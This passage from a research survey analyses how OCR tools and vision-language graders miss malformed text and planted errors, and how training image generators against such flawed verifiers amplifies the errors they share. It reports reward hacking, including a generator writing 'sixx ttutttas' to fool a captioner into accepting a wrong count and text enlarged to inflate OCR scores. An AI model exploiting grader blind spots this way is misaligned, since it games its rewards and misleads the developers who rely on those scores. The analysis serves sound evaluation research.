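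The trained model scored 58.1 out of 100, compared with 30.2 for GPT-4o, and its results on ordinary text tests barely changed. Models, including GPT and a larger Qwen2.5-VL, helped decide which characters in the test counted as visible, so the answer key may contain some of their mistakes. The result still suggests that training can weaken a model's tendency to fill in missing text.

When an OCR tool checks a VLM's transcript of a document, both can make the same errors. If both fill a gap in the text with the most likely word, they will often produce the same one. They are less likely to produce the same digit for a covered one in a serial number, because the surrounding text gives no clue to it.

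### How far different tools rely on language

*Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (Liang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) shows that a text-recognition model can replace misspelled words with real ones. The researchers altered the text of 112 English document pages, rendered it as clean images and gave the images to DeepSeek-OCR. When they swapped two letters of "already" to make "ayreadl", the model returned "already". When they shuffled the letters of "repeated" into "eepetadr", it returned "expected". Both misspellings were printed clearly, so the model had no need to restore the text.

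Swapped letters reduce DeepSeek-OCR's precision more when the model receives less visual detail. Its modes differ in how many image features they use to represent a page. Swapping two letters in 10% of the words lowered precision by 9.9 points in Tiny mode, which uses the fewest features, and by 4.2 points in Base mode.

Liang and colleagues also replaced every word with random letters, so knowing English was no help, and compared several types of reader. The table gives average precision in percent.

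| Reader | Ordinary text | Random letters |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-OCR, Tiny mode | 88.0 | 19.8 |
| DeepSeek-OCR, Small mode | 95.2 | 42.1 |
| DeepSeek-OCR, Base mode | 97.9 | 61.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 98.7 | 56.8 |
| GOT-OCR | 98.0 | 57.7 |
| MonkeyOCR 3B | 97.4 | 80.0 |
| PaddleOCR-v5 | 94.4 | 89.5 |

PaddleOCR read nearly 90% of the random mixed-case strings, so most of the text was legible, even though such strings are harder to read because a capital S and a small s look alike without context. The other tools in the table generate text as a language model does, predicting each piece partly from what came before. PaddleOCR locates the text first and then recognises the characters separately, which makes it less prone to guessing whole words.

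On this evidence, PaddleOCR is the safer choice for catching a misspelled sign. It still cannot report a malformed letter, because it outputs the closest standard character, which for an E with four bars is E. A developer who tests a tool only on misspellings could therefore conclude that it reads exactly what is there, and then use it to grade pictures of correctly spelled words with malformed letters.

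### A checker trained to report malformed letters

Zhu and colleagues describe two ways in which existing text-recognition tools fail on generated text. A tool may read a flawed character as the normal one ("misinterpretation"), or it may skip text that is badly blurred or distorted ("invisibility").

A text-recognition tool can raise the score by skipping text that nobody requested. If the image shows a clean "OPEN", as requested, above a line of smeared, letter-like marks and the tool ignores them, the score is 1. If the tool skips part of the requested text, the edit distance grows and the generator loses reward, as it should.

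Zhu and colleagues assembled about 1.4 million samples to train TextPecker, a checker that reports such defects. Nearly half come from pictures made by various image generators. An OCR tool transcribed each one, and annotators corrected the transcript and marked the malformed characters. The rest are synthetic. For Chinese, which has more than 8,000 characters, a program deleted strokes, swapped them or inserted strokes from other characters, and drew the results on varied backgrounds. It also drew normal text so that the checker would not learn to flag everything.

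The researchers fine-tuned two VLMs, Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3-8B, on these samples. They then tested how well various readers count the malformed characters in a picture. The table gives F1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Reader | F1, English | F1, Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| PP-OCRv5 | 0.000 | 0.024 |
| GOT-OCR-2.0 | 0.000 | 0.008 |
| MonkeyOCR | 0.000 | 0.025 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.032 | 0.017 |
| GPT-5 | 0.170 | 0.226 |
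| InternVL3-8B | 0.183 | 0.153 |
| Trained checker, from Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.862 | 0.925 |
| Trained checker, from InternVL3-8B | 0.870 | 0.927 |

The three OCR tools scored zero partly because of the test's design. The general VLMs had instructions to replace each malformed character with a special marker, which ordinary OCR tools can't output. The zeros show that these tools can't be used to check for this defect, but not what their internal features contain. The low scores for GPT-5 and the untrained Qwen3-VL are more informative, because both had instructions to look for malformed characters and still missed most of them.

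The test is also fairly lenient, because a count passes if it is within a factor of 0.7 of the right one. For a picture with ten malformed characters, any count from 7 to 14 passes, even if the reader flagged the wrong characters. The Qwen-based checker found 97% of the English cases, but 22% of its reports were wrong, so it will sometimes penalise good letters.

Most of the test pictures came from the same generators as the training data. On pictures from Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, a generator not used for training, a trained checker reached an F1 of 0.75 on normal text and 0.57 on extremely stylised lettering. Artistic fonts distort standard letter shapes by design, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to say what counts as an error in them.

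### What the new reward changed

Zhu and colleagues then used the Qwen-based checker as a reward. Half of it measures how well the words match the request. The other half is a quality score,

Q = 1 − 5 · Nₐ/Nₚ,

where Nₐ is the number of characters that the checker flags, Nₚ is the number of characters in the picture, and Q cannot fall below zero. The factor of 5 makes rare defects costly. On a sign with 20 characters, one malformed letter lowers Q from 1 to 0.75. On the "OPEN" sign it lowers Q to zero.

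They trained three image generators with this reward and, for comparison, with a plain OCR reward. The table gives the checker's own scores on English and Chinese prompts. For these scores the factor is 1 instead of 5, so quality is roughly the share of characters the checker classifies as well formed.

| Generator | Quality: untrained / OCR reward / checker reward | Text match: untrained / OCR reward / checker reward |
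|---|---|---|
| Flux.1-dev, English | 0.672 / 0.976 / 0.988 | 0.336 / 0.602 / 0.719 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 medium, English | 0.671 / 0.940 / 0.959 | 0.265 / 0.462 / 0.506 |
| Qwen-Image, English | 0.964 / 0.989 / 0.992 | 0.729 / 0.827 / 0.837 |
| Qwen-Image, Chinese | 0.933 / 0.953 / 0.973 | 0.810 / 0.874 / 0.897 |

The plain OCR reward did far better than its F1 of zero would suggest. It cut the share of malformed characters in Flux's pictures from about 33% to 2.4%, which is 96% of the reduction that the new reward achieved. This is probably because the tool misreads or skips badly malformed letters, which lowers the reward, so only defects slight enough for the tool to repair go unpenalised. In Chinese, where a character missing one stroke can still be easy to recognise, the OCR reward achieved only half of the new reward's reduction.

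The checker that supplied one of the two rewards also produced these scores. This could bias the comparison between the rewards, because a generator trained against the checker may have learned only to avoid what it flags. The large improvement from the reward based on the older OCR tool doesn't have this problem, since those generators weren't trained against the checker, and it is therefore the best-supported result in the table.

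More than a third of the gain in text match came from changing the matching rule, not from better reading. Zhu and colleagues changed the reward for Flux one step at a time. Matching the text word by word, still with PP-OCRv5 as the reader, raised text match from 0.602 to 0.644 and left quality at 0.976. Replacing the reader with the trained checker raised text match to 0.702 and quality to 0.984, and adding Q raised them to 0.719 and 0.988.

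On other benchmarks, the new reward sometimes produced worse scores. With Stable Diffusion 3.5 on CVTG-2K, the checker gave the OCR-trained version a higher text-match score than the version trained with the new reward (0.671 compared with 0.593), while the benchmark's own accuracy measure favoured the latter by a similar margin. Zhu and colleagues attribute the disagreement to OCR-based measures overrating flawed text. That explanation is plausible, but the checker itself scored the OCR-trained version higher, so someone would have to look at the images to settle the question.

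### Legible text that the tool rejects

OCR tools also mark down text that people can read. In one example from *GDRO* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an image generator drew the requested words correctly but at a steep slant, and the OCR tool gave the picture 0.50 out of 1. For the same prompt, a generator trained with Flow-GRPO, a method by Liu and colleagues, made the text large and straight. The score rose to 1, but the text dominated the picture and much of the requested scene was missing.

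Wang and colleagues propose a different training method, GDRO, which uses pictures drawn and scored in advance instead of drawing new ones throughout training. They compared it with two stages of Flow-GRPO by showing 21 people pictures for 20 prompts from each, along with ones from the untrained Flux.1-dev. For each prompt, people voted for the picture with the most accurate text and the one with the best overall quality, and they could call a tie between the trained versions.

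| Version | OCR score | Votes for text accuracy | Votes for quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Flux.1-dev | 0.58 | 1.9% | 33.1% |
| GDRO | 0.87 | 5.5% | 33.8% |
| Flow-GRPO, earlier stage | 0.87 | 3.8% | 17.9% |
| Flow-GRPO, later stage | 0.95 | 6.2% | 8.1% |
| Tie | – | 82.6% | 7.1% |

Wang and colleagues conclude from the many ties that the trained versions were about equally accurate despite their different OCR scores, but the ties alone don't prove this. If three of the 20 pictures had half their letters wrong, the average score would fall by 0.075, about the gap between 0.87 and 0.95, and people could still call a tie on the other 17. But then most of the votes that weren't ties should have gone to the later stage of Flow-GRPO, and it received hardly more than GDRO. At least some of the later stage's higher score seems to come from text that is easier for the tool to read but no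 more accurate for people.

The votes for quality are clearer. The later stage of Flow-GRPO received only 8% of them, a quarter of GDRO's share, despite having the highest OCR score. GDRO had the same problem when the penalty for moving away from the original model was weaker. Its OCR score rose quickly while a combined measure of text and picture quality fell.

Here the tool rejects good text, whereas with the repaired letter it accepts bad text. Both faults can affect the same generator at once. Fixing a slightly malformed letter doesn't raise the generator's score, but turning a slanted inscription into a banner raises it a lot.

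### Separate questions about words, letters and shapes

Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TextAlign*, replace the OCR tool in the reward with Qwen3.5-9B, a VLM that makes eight yes-or-no checks at three levels:

- **Whole picture:** is there no readable text, or are any characters badly misshapen?
- **Words:** are any words missing, added or replaced?
- **Letters:** are any letters missing, added or replaced?

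The reward is the share of checks that find no defect. A sign with one misshapen letter and no other defect scores 7/8, as does a sign with every letter misshapen but the words still recognisable.

Cui and colleagues introduced the check on shapes because OCR engines only predict strings, but the VLM may not answer it reliably. In the test by Zhu and colleagues, the untrained Qwen3-VL-8B had an F1 of only 0.032 for malformed English characters. Qwen3.5-9B is newer, and a yes-or-no question is easier than a count. Still, a VLM that seldom notices malformed letters would answer "no" for nearly every picture, so the check would add the same amount to nearly every score.

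Cui and colleagues measured text accuracy with another reader, PaddleOCR-VL-1.5, and found that the similarity between requested and drawn text rose after training from 0.577 to 0.608 for FLUX.1-dev and from 0.874 to 0.889 for Z-Image-Turbo. Using a separate reader guards against a generator that has only learned to score well with Qwen, but scores from a reader that repairs letters can't show whether their shapes improved. People also preferred the trained versions for text fidelity, which is better evidence, though their votes don't separate shape from spelling.

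### When two tools agree

A common safeguard is to repeat the measurement with a second OCR tool, as Hong and Zhou did in their study of long Wikipedia passages of 64 to 512 words. Word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the original, so it can exceed 1 if a generator adds a lot of text.

| Image generator | Word error rate, PaddleOCR | Word error rate, DeepSeek-OCR |
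|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1.5, medium quality | 0.347 | 0.351 |
| GPT-Image-1.5, low quality | 0.613 | 0.511 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.642 | 0.651 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 0.732 | 0.716 |
| Flux.2-Pro | 1.450 | 1.648 |

Hong and Zhou call the two sets of results consistent and conclude that the choice of OCR tool has little effect on their evaluation. This is fair for ranking the generators, since both tools put them in the same order, but their agreement doesn't show that either tool's error rate is right.

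Suppose the pictures contain 100 malformed words, and each tool repairs 80 of them and reports the other 20. Both tools understate the problem fivefold, and their counts agree whether they repair the same words or make their repairs independently. A word-by-word comparison would distinguish these cases. Together, the tools would report 36 of the malformed words if their repairs were independent, but only 20 if their repairs were identical, in which case the other 80 would look like correct text that both tools had confirmed.

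The blind spots of PaddleOCR and DeepSeek-OCR should overlap somewhat, because PaddleOCR labelled part of DeepSeek-OCR's training data and both tools return standard characters for malformed ones. The overlap should be smaller for misspelled or blurred words, because DeepSeek-OCR relied much more on language in the tests by Liang and colleagues.

The one large gap in DeepSeek-OCR's favour fits this. GPT-Image-1.5 often blurs its text at low quality, and GPT-4.1 rated only 37% of its low-quality pages fully readable, compared with 91% at medium quality. DeepSeek-OCR found fewer errors on the low-quality pages than PaddleOCR did. It may have filled in blurred words from context, which would be easy with ordinary Wikipedia prose, or it may be better at reading blurred text. The error rates fit both explanations, so a person would have to compare the pictures with both transcripts to tell which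 is right.

Hong and Zhou had people check GPT-4.1's readability scores on 400 pictures. The scores correlated with human judgment at 0.785. Removing eight outliers raised the correlation to 0.920. In those eight pictures, people found more than 30% of the characters unreadable, while GPT-4.1 rated about 95% of them as clear.

GPT-4.1 approved eight pictures, out of 400, in which more than 30% of the characters were unreadable. People judged 95.4% of the characters clear on average, so at most about 60 pictures could have been this bad. GPT-4.1 therefore approved at least one in eight of the worst pictures, which are the ones a grader is mainly meant to catch.

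## Captioners and question-answering models as graders

A detector returns boxes and an OCR tool returns characters, so neither can judge whether a dog is chasing a ball or whether a shadow falls the right way. A VLM can at least attempt such judgments. Developers use VLMs as graders in two ways. In the caption design, the VLM describes the image without seeing the prompt, and a program compares the description with the prompt. In the question design, the VLM answers questions about the image or scores it directly.

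### What a description or a question leaves out

Suppose the prompt is "a dog asleep under a red bench" and the generator paints the bench green. If the captioner writes "a dog sleeping under a bench", comparing the caption with the prompt can't reveal the wrong colour, because the same caption would fit a correct picture.

Captions leave out a lot, and may omit details that the model can identify when asked about them. *CaptionQA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) had a language model answer about 50 multiple-choice questions per image from a VLM's caption alone. VLMs with nearly equal scores on ordinary image-question tests scored up to 32% lower when their captions replaced the image.

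The comparison between the prompt and the captioner's description can lose information too. The caption reward in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* uses the recall version of BERTScore, which measures how closely each word of the prompt matches a word in the description. It doesn't penalize extra words in the description, so if the picture contains a second, unrequested dog, the score may not fall even when the captioner mentions it.

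One advantage of the caption design is that the captioner doesn't see the prompt, so the prompt can't influence the caption. A question like "Is the bench red?" directs the VLM to the right detail but also suggests an answer. *VaPR* (2025) reports that versions of LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL tended to answer yes even when the correct answer was no.

*System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (2026) measures this tendency with pairs of nearly identical prompts, one with the true answer yes and the other no. The bias is the share of yes answers minus the share that should be yes. Since half of the true answers are yes, this works out as

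yes-bias = (false acceptance rate − false rejection rate)/2.

A grader that accepts 40% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones has a bias of 15 points. A grader that makes each error 25% of the time has no bias but still accepts a quarter of wrong answers. Correcting the bias can also overshoot. After preference training in *VaPR*, the models answered "no" more often than "yes".

Names can also suggest answers. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) tested how well models count in altered pictures, such as an Adidas logo with four stripes. Adding the subject's name to the picture lowered accuracy by a further 2 to 6 points, presumably because the models relied more on what they knew about the brand. A question that names the subject could have a similar effect.

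Graders that rely on questions can also miss errors the questions don't cover. Soft-TIFA, the grader in GenEval 2, checks only the requirements in the prompt. *POET* (2025) goes further and instructs its grader that content the prompt doesn't mention should generally not count as a mismatch. That is reasonable for a background the user left open, but it also excuses errors such as a third arm on a person.

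### A written number in place of the right count

The caption reward produced an early example of a generator exploiting a VLM's weakness. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* trained Stable Diffusion v1.4 on prompts that combined 45 common animals with three activities: riding a bike, playing chess and washing dishes. LLaVA captioned the images by answering the question "what is happening in this image?"

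The pictures came to match the prompts much better, but nearly all of them also became more like cartoons, which nobody had asked for. The paper suggests this may be because animals usually do such things in illustrations, or because simple cartoons are easier for LLaVA to recognise.

When prompts asked for a given number of animals, the generator learned to write something resembling the number on the picture instead of drawing that many animals. In the published example, the words "sixx ttutttas" appear above eight turtles. LLaVA treated the lettering as evidence of the count, a weakness known as susceptibility to typographic attacks.

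The generator learned during training to exploit a blind spot in the captioner, which is different from two models miscounting the same turtles. An object detector would have counted the turtles without reading the lettering. The paper doesn't report how often the failure occurred, and LLaVA was an early VLM, so the example shows only that a caption reward can fail this way.

### Planted errors that graders miss

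*Seeing Isn't Believing* (Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues, 2026) reports failure rates for newer graders. It started from 600 prompts about images and 750 prompts asking for pictures. Gemini models produced a good answer or picture for each, then altered it in one of 40 ways, such as changing a car's colour or pointing a shadow towards the light. Annotators checked the alterations and separated real errors from harmless changes. The final set contains more than 4,000 altered outputs.

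Four VLMs (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5-397B) graded them, and the table shows the range of their miss rates. When a grader scored one output at a time, it missed an error if the error didn't change its score. When it compared the original with the altered version, it missed the error if it didn't choose the original. When it had the original as a reference, it missed the error if it gave the altered version a perfect score.

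| Grading method | Errors missed in text | Errors missed in pictures |
|---|---|---|
| One output, plain instructions | 32–44% | 46–55% |
| One output, separate criteria | 25–33% | 33–47% |
| Original against altered, plain instructions | 13–23% | 32–36% |
| Original against altered, separate criteria | 12–16% | 18–26% |
| Altered output scored with the original as reference | 15–22% | 22–30% |

The highest miss rate, 56%, came from a grader that scored single pictures with a general rubric. Khan and colleagues recommend comparing pairs on separate criteria. But the low miss rates in the lower rows depend on having a correct version to compare with, which a developer checking a single new description doesn't have.

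The upper rows may even overstate how well the graders detect errors. With plain instructions, the scores for text changed after 56% to 68% of the real errors, but they also changed after 50% to 57% of the harmless alterations. Many of the apparent detections could therefore be responses to changed wording rather than to errors. The graders had a related problem when comparing pairs, usually preferring one version even when both were equally good.

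When grading images, the graders most often missed violations of physics and common sense, such as a glass that falls without breaking. They most easily detected clashing styles and incomplete scenes. When scoring text one output at a time, they did worst on wrong objects and attributes and on subtle changes of meaning. Some graders mentioned an error in their explanation without lowering the score, but counting these cases as detections improved the results only slightly.

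*ImagenWorld* (2026) found a similar weakness when a VLM graded generated pictures whose errors had not been planted. The VLM's scores agreed well with people's on whether a picture matched its prompt, but were too high for pictures with visible defects such as unreadable text. A VLM can therefore check more than a detector can, but it may still miss malformed details.

These results measure false acceptances, not shared errors. Gemini was instructed to make the planted mistakes, so a grader's miss rate corresponds to p₂, the share of false outputs that the verifier would accept, in the formula for shared errors. The miss rate can't show whether Gemini is worse at noticing mistakes it makes on its own.

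### Leniency towards every model's mistakes

A grader that approves many of one policy's mistakes may simply approve many mistakes by any policy. Andrade, Cha and colleagues call this tendency agreement bias in *Let's Think in Two Steps* (2025). They studied agents that carry out tasks on websites and computers, such as finding and buying the cheapest product in a category. A VLM was given the task, the screenshots and the agent's actions, and judged whether the agent had succeeded. Scripts with access to the state of the website or computer supplied the correct verdicts.

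The roughly 1,300 attempts came from two agents, one built on Gemini 2.5 Flash and the other on UI-TARS-1.5, a model specialised in operating computers. The table includes results for a two-step method the researchers propose.

| Verifier | Failures detected: usual / two-step | Successes accepted: usual / two-step |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 34% / 51% | 96% / 90% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 40% / 65% | 96% / 92% |
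| Qwen3-235B | 51% / 70% | 93% / 89% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55% / 76% | 94% / 88% |
| GPT-4.1 | 64% / 78% | 90% / 87% |
| GPT-5 | 78% / 87% | 86% / 85% |

The paper reports failure detection as low as 50%, but the weakest models in the table scored lower. Gemini 2.5 Flash approved 45% of the Gemini agent's failures, but models from other families approved more of them, with Qwen3-235B at 49% and GPT-4.1 mini at 60%. A developer who tested only Gemini 2.5 Flash would miss this comparison and could take the 45% as a sign that it shares the agent's errors.

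General leniency is enough to produce such numbers. If a verifier approves 45% of failures regardless of which agent produced them, then p₂ is 0.45, the correlation ρ can be zero, and 45% of the policy's mistakes still get through. Testing the same verifier on comparable mistakes from several policies can help distinguish leniency from shared errors. A high approval rate for all of them suggests leniency, while a high rate for only one suggests shared errors. Gemini 2.5 Flash detected fewer of the Gemini agent's failures (47%) than of the UI-TARS agent's (63%), but the two agents worked on different tasks, so this gap alone doesn't show whether Gemini shares its own agent's errors.

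The two problems have different remedies. Andrade and colleagues conclude that using one or more verifiers from another model family is not enough. A majority vote can't correct a model that leans towards the wrong answer each time, and voting over repeated answers from one model raised failure detection on the web tasks only from 47% to 48%.

Their method keeps the same model but splits grading into two steps. First, the VLM reads the task, looks at the starting screen, and writes down what a successful attempt would involve. Then it sees the attempt and judges it using those notes. If the task is to buy the cheapest product, the notes might include sorting by price, which makes it easier to notice that the agent bought the first search result. With this method, Gemini 2.5 Flash detected 76% of failures, up from 55%, but it also rejected more successes.

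The stricter verdicts also helped the agent more during its tasks. On the web tasks, feedback from the usual verifier raised the agent's success rate from 45% to 46%, while feedback from the two-step verifier raised it to 54%. An image grader could use the same method by listing what the prompt requires before looking at the picture, but the study tested only agents.

### Favouring a model's own family

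Comparing how a model grades itself and others is harder than it sounds, because a good model may give itself high scores for good reasons. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, dealt with this by having 12 VLMs grade one another:

1. Each model wrote a one-sentence caption for each of 4,500 photographs.
2. Each model scored all 54,000 captions, once with human captions as a reference and once without, for a total of 1.3 million scores.
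3. A program averaged the scores for every pair of grader and caption writer. It rescaled each grader's averages to the same mean and spread, then did the same for the averages that each writer received.

After this, a positive value means a grader rates a writer more highly than the other graders do. Because all the graders saw the same captions, a good writer doesn't get a positive value just for being good.

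All 12 models favoured their own captions, with and without the references. With references, the values ranged from 0.49 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 3.02 for InternVL2.5-8B, with GPT-4o near the bottom at 0.55. With 12 graders, the largest value the method allows is about 3.3. The values are measured in units of the spread among graders, so if the other 11 nearly agree, a lead of a point or two on the original 100-point scale can produce a value of 3. The preference is consistent, but these values don't measure how much it would change a score.

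The evidence for favouritism within families is weaker. Among four models built on Qwen, nine of the 12 values for one model rating another were positive. If positive and negative values were equally likely, nine or more would be positive about 7% of the time. LLaVA-1.5 also favoured two later LLaVA models, with values of 1.40 and 1.30. Koyama and colleagues point out that one of these reuses parts of LLaVA-1.5 and its training data, and the other was trained on captions written by a LLaVA model. But GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2, which come from different developers, also strongly favoured each other, so a developer can't rely on brand names to predict which graders will favour a model.

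Evidence is mixed on whether language models that grade text favor their own writing or that of related models. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) finds no detectable preference for a model's own text in the data it examines, but cites a study that found a preference of 3.4 to 8.4 points for models of the same family. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) warns that simple comparisons can fail to separate such a preference from real differences in quality.

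Favouritism also differs from shared error. A grader biased towards its own style gives extra credit to correct and incorrect captions alike, which distorts rankings even if it detects every mistake. One of the captions that Koyama and colleagues print looks like a shared error. Gemini 2.5 Pro described some wood as beehives and mentioned a beekeeper who wasn't in the photograph. It then gave the caption a perfect score, compared with an average of 0.76 for its own captions. Most of the other graders scored the caption below their averages. Finding out how often this happens would require marking the mistakes in the captions and comparing scores on only the captions that contain them.

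A weighted combination of five graders reduced the preference for their own captions to nearly zero. The combination agreed with human judgments about as well as GPT-4o did on one benchmark and slightly less well on another. Combining graders can cancel out differing preferences, but it can't correct a mistake that all five make.

### When policy and grader are one network

Blind spots overlap most when a network checks its own output. *Improving Alignment in LVLMs with Debiased Self-Judgment* (2025) had a VLM score its own descriptions of 500 images, then score the descriptions again without the images. The two sets of scores had a moderate positive correlation, so the scores depended partly on how plausible the descriptions sounded. A survey of verifiers for robots, *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), argues more generally that signals from inside a model describe the model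 and only indirectly the task.

Huang, Du and Snoek (2026), in *Perturb, Repair, Verify*, nevertheless trained a verifier this way. Their method, PROVE, gives one small VLM, Qwen3.5-2B, three roles. It starts from an image with a caption that is supposed to be correct, such as one that mentions four divers:

1. As Mutator, the network proposes one small change to an object, attribute, number or relation, such as "five divers" for "four divers". An ordinary program makes the replacement.
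2. As Verifier, it judges whether the new caption fits the image and explains why.
3. As Repairer, it reads the explanation and tries to correct the caption.
4. As Verifier again, it judges the repaired caption.

The Mutator earns 1 point if the Verifier accepts the altered caption and 0.5 if the Verifier rejects the repaired one. The Repairer earns 0.8 if the Verifier accepts its caption and 0.7 if the verdict changes between the two checks. Both lose a little for long edits. The Verifier earns no points and changes only because all three roles share the same weights.

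These rewards allow the network to confirm its own mistakes. If the Verifier rejects "five divers" and accepts the repair to "four", the Repairer earns about 1.5. If the Verifier wrongly accepts "five divers", the Repairer can leave the caption unchanged, pass the second check and still earn 0.8. The reward never compares the repaired caption with the original, so it can't correct the network if the network can't count the divers in any of its roles.

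The problem is limited because the network doesn't choose the starting captions. An independent audit found 90.1% of the sampled captions fully faithful and 1.7% materially wrong. Changing one detail of a correct caption usually creates a real error, even if the network interprets the image incorrectly. The Mutator also gets the highest reward for errors that the Verifier accepts, which directs training towards the Verifier's weak points.

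The researchers then checked the results against labels from outside the loop:

| External check | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts on a fixed test set | 75.8% | 83.6% |
| Edits that create a real, local error | 82.4% | 92.1% |
| Faithful, minimal repairs | 55.2% | 73.4% |
| Whole sequence correct | 40.8% | 64.2% |

The network had therefore learned more than how to agree with itself. Its average on four benchmarks that require telling apart nearly identical captions rose from 83.2% to 86.9%. Training on verdicts from a larger, stronger VLM reached 86.3%. The self-checking loop did at least as well, but used about 20% more computing time.

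The gains did not extend to every kind of checking. On ViVerBench, a benchmark for visual verifiers, the average score over three training runs fell from 55.2% to 53.1%. The rate at which the network approved its own repairs also did not reliably track progress. Between two checkpoints, that rate rose from 46% to 57%, while the average score on three broader benchmarks fell slightly.

The audit reports overall accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the remaining wrong verdicts are mostly false acceptances. It also tests planted errors rather than the mistakes the network makes when describing an image unprompted, which it is most likely to repeat as a verifier. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the shared Verifier can reinforce its own perceptual mistakes. The remaining failures they found involved small or hidden objects, crowded scenes, overlapping items that are hard to count, and captions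 that invite a guess from general knowledge.

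## What training against a flawed verifier does to shared errors

A verifier used only to check finished outputs misses some share of the policy's mistakes. Training the policy on the verifier's verdicts as well can increase that share, because the policy learns to produce more of whatever the verifier accepts.

### How selection works

In each round of training against a verifier, the policy samples several outputs, the verifier scores them, and training makes the accepted kinds of output more frequent. The updated policy then generates the next round's samples. No step checks whether an accepted output is right.

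Suppose 80% of a policy's outputs are right, 15% are ordinary errors, and 5% are shared errors. The verifier accepts 90% of the right outputs, 5% of the ordinary errors, and 98% of the shared errors. In the simplest model, each round of training multiplies the share of each kind of output by its acceptance rate, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%.

| Round | Right | Ordinary errors | Shared errors | Verifier accepts |
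|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80.0% | 15.0% | 5.0% | 77.7% |
| 1 | 92.7% | 1.0% | 6.3% | 89.7% |
| 2 | 93.1% | 0.1% | 6.9% | 90.5% |
| 10 | 87.2% | 0% | 12.8% | 91.0% |
| 20 | 74.4% | 0% | 25.6% | 92.0% |
| 40 | 34.7% | 0% | 65.3% | 95.2% |

The policy improves in the first two rounds of training because the ordinary errors disappear. After that it gets worse, and by round 20 it is right less often than at the start. The acceptance rate rises throughout, so a developer who watched only that number would think the policy was steadily improving.

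After n rounds, the ratio of shared errors to right outputs is

(0.05/0.80) · (0.98/0.90)ⁿ.

Shared errors therefore gain on correct outputs only if the verifier accepts them at a higher rate. If it accepted 98% of both, the ratio of shared errors to correct outputs would stay at 1 to 16 however long training lasted. If it accepted 80% of the shared errors and 90% of the correct outputs, the shared errors would fall below 1% by round 20. False rejections matter as much as false acceptances because they lower the acceptance rate of correct outputs.

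Perceptual tools reject many correct outputs. The audit by Kamath and colleagues implies that GenEval passed at most 81% of the Gemini pictures that people accepted. Text recognition has the same problem with slanted lettering, which lost out to large, straight text in experiments by Wang and colleagues.

An average acceptance rate can hide which prompts this happens on. Methods such as Flow-GRPO compare only outputs for the same prompt, so the condition applies to each prompt separately. A verifier that accepts 90% of right outputs overall might accept all of them on nine out of ten prompts and none on the tenth. Shared errors would then come to dominate the outputs for the tenth prompt and become less common on the rest.

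The model is a simplification. Training a real policy on one prompt also affects its responses to others, and many training methods penalise moving far from the starting policy. Twenty rounds therefore do not correspond to any particular number of training steps.

### Why random errors do less harm

Much of the theory of imperfect rewards assumes that the verifier errs at random. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines error as random when the chance of a wrong verdict depends only on whether the output is right, and as systematic when it also depends on the prompt and on what the output contains. Shared errors are systematic, because the verifier accepts the same kind of mistake each time.

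Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse random errors in GRPO, the training method that Flow-GRPO adapts to images. In the simplest version of their model, the share p of wrong outputs for a prompt changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate, σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, and J is the share of right outputs the verifier accepts minus the share of wrong ones it accepts. Everything except J is positive, so wrong outputs die out if J is above zero and take over if it is below.

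To test this, they trained a 3-billion-parameter language model to write Python and flipped the verdicts at random. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of the problems. Training raised this to 20.8% with accurate verdicts, 18.6% with J at 0.7 and 13.4% with J at zero. With J at −0.1, accuracy fell to 0.16%.

Rad and colleagues conclude that random error slows learning without changing the final result. Their runs were too short to confirm that the final result is unaffected, and *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* casts doubt on that claim. In that study, random errors in the reward reduced the accuracy of two small models trained on school mathematics, and the loss persisted even with much more computation.

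Shared errors cause a different problem, because J itself changes during training. In the worked example, the verifier at first accepts 28% of all wrong outputs, so J is 0.90 − 0.28 = 0.62, which looks safe. But selection removes the errors that the verifier catches. J falls to 0.04 after one round and to −0.07 after two, when the policy starts to get worse. Rad and colleagues note that the rates may drift as the policy changes, but held them fixed in their experiments. A developer who measured J only once, before training, would not notice the drop.

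### What a noise correction assumes

If the error rates are known, a program can correct the rewards. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, treat the verifier as a random channel with one rate of false acceptance, FP, and one of false rejection, FN. One of their two corrections makes the observed reward r unbiased. The usual way to do so is to replace it with

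(r − FP)/(1 − FP − FN).

Wrong outputs earn r = 1 with probability FP and correct outputs earn it with probability 1 − FN, so the corrected reward averages 0 for wrong outputs and 1 for correct ones. Cai and colleagues report that training with the corrected reward gives better results on mathematical reasoning than uncorrected training.

The correction assumes that every wrong output has the same chance of acceptance, which is false when errors depend on the item. In the worked example, the false positive rate is 0.2825 and the false negative rate is 0.10, so the corrected rewards average 1 for right outputs, −0.38 for ordinary errors and 1.13 for shared errors. Shared errors still get the highest average reward because the formula only shifts and scales the rewards, which keeps their order.

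*Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) allows the rates to vary by prompt in theory, but in practice it estimates a single pair from a small calibration set and leaves varying rates to future work. Even separate rates for each prompt would not be enough if the verifier accepts one wrong answer to a prompt and rejects another.

Cai and colleagues also use a small language model to recheck rejected answers and estimate how many were correct. Giving credit for those correct answers would reduce the advantage of shared errors. But the recheck covers only rejected answers, so it cannot find mistakes that the verifier accepted.

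### Systematic errors planted on purpose

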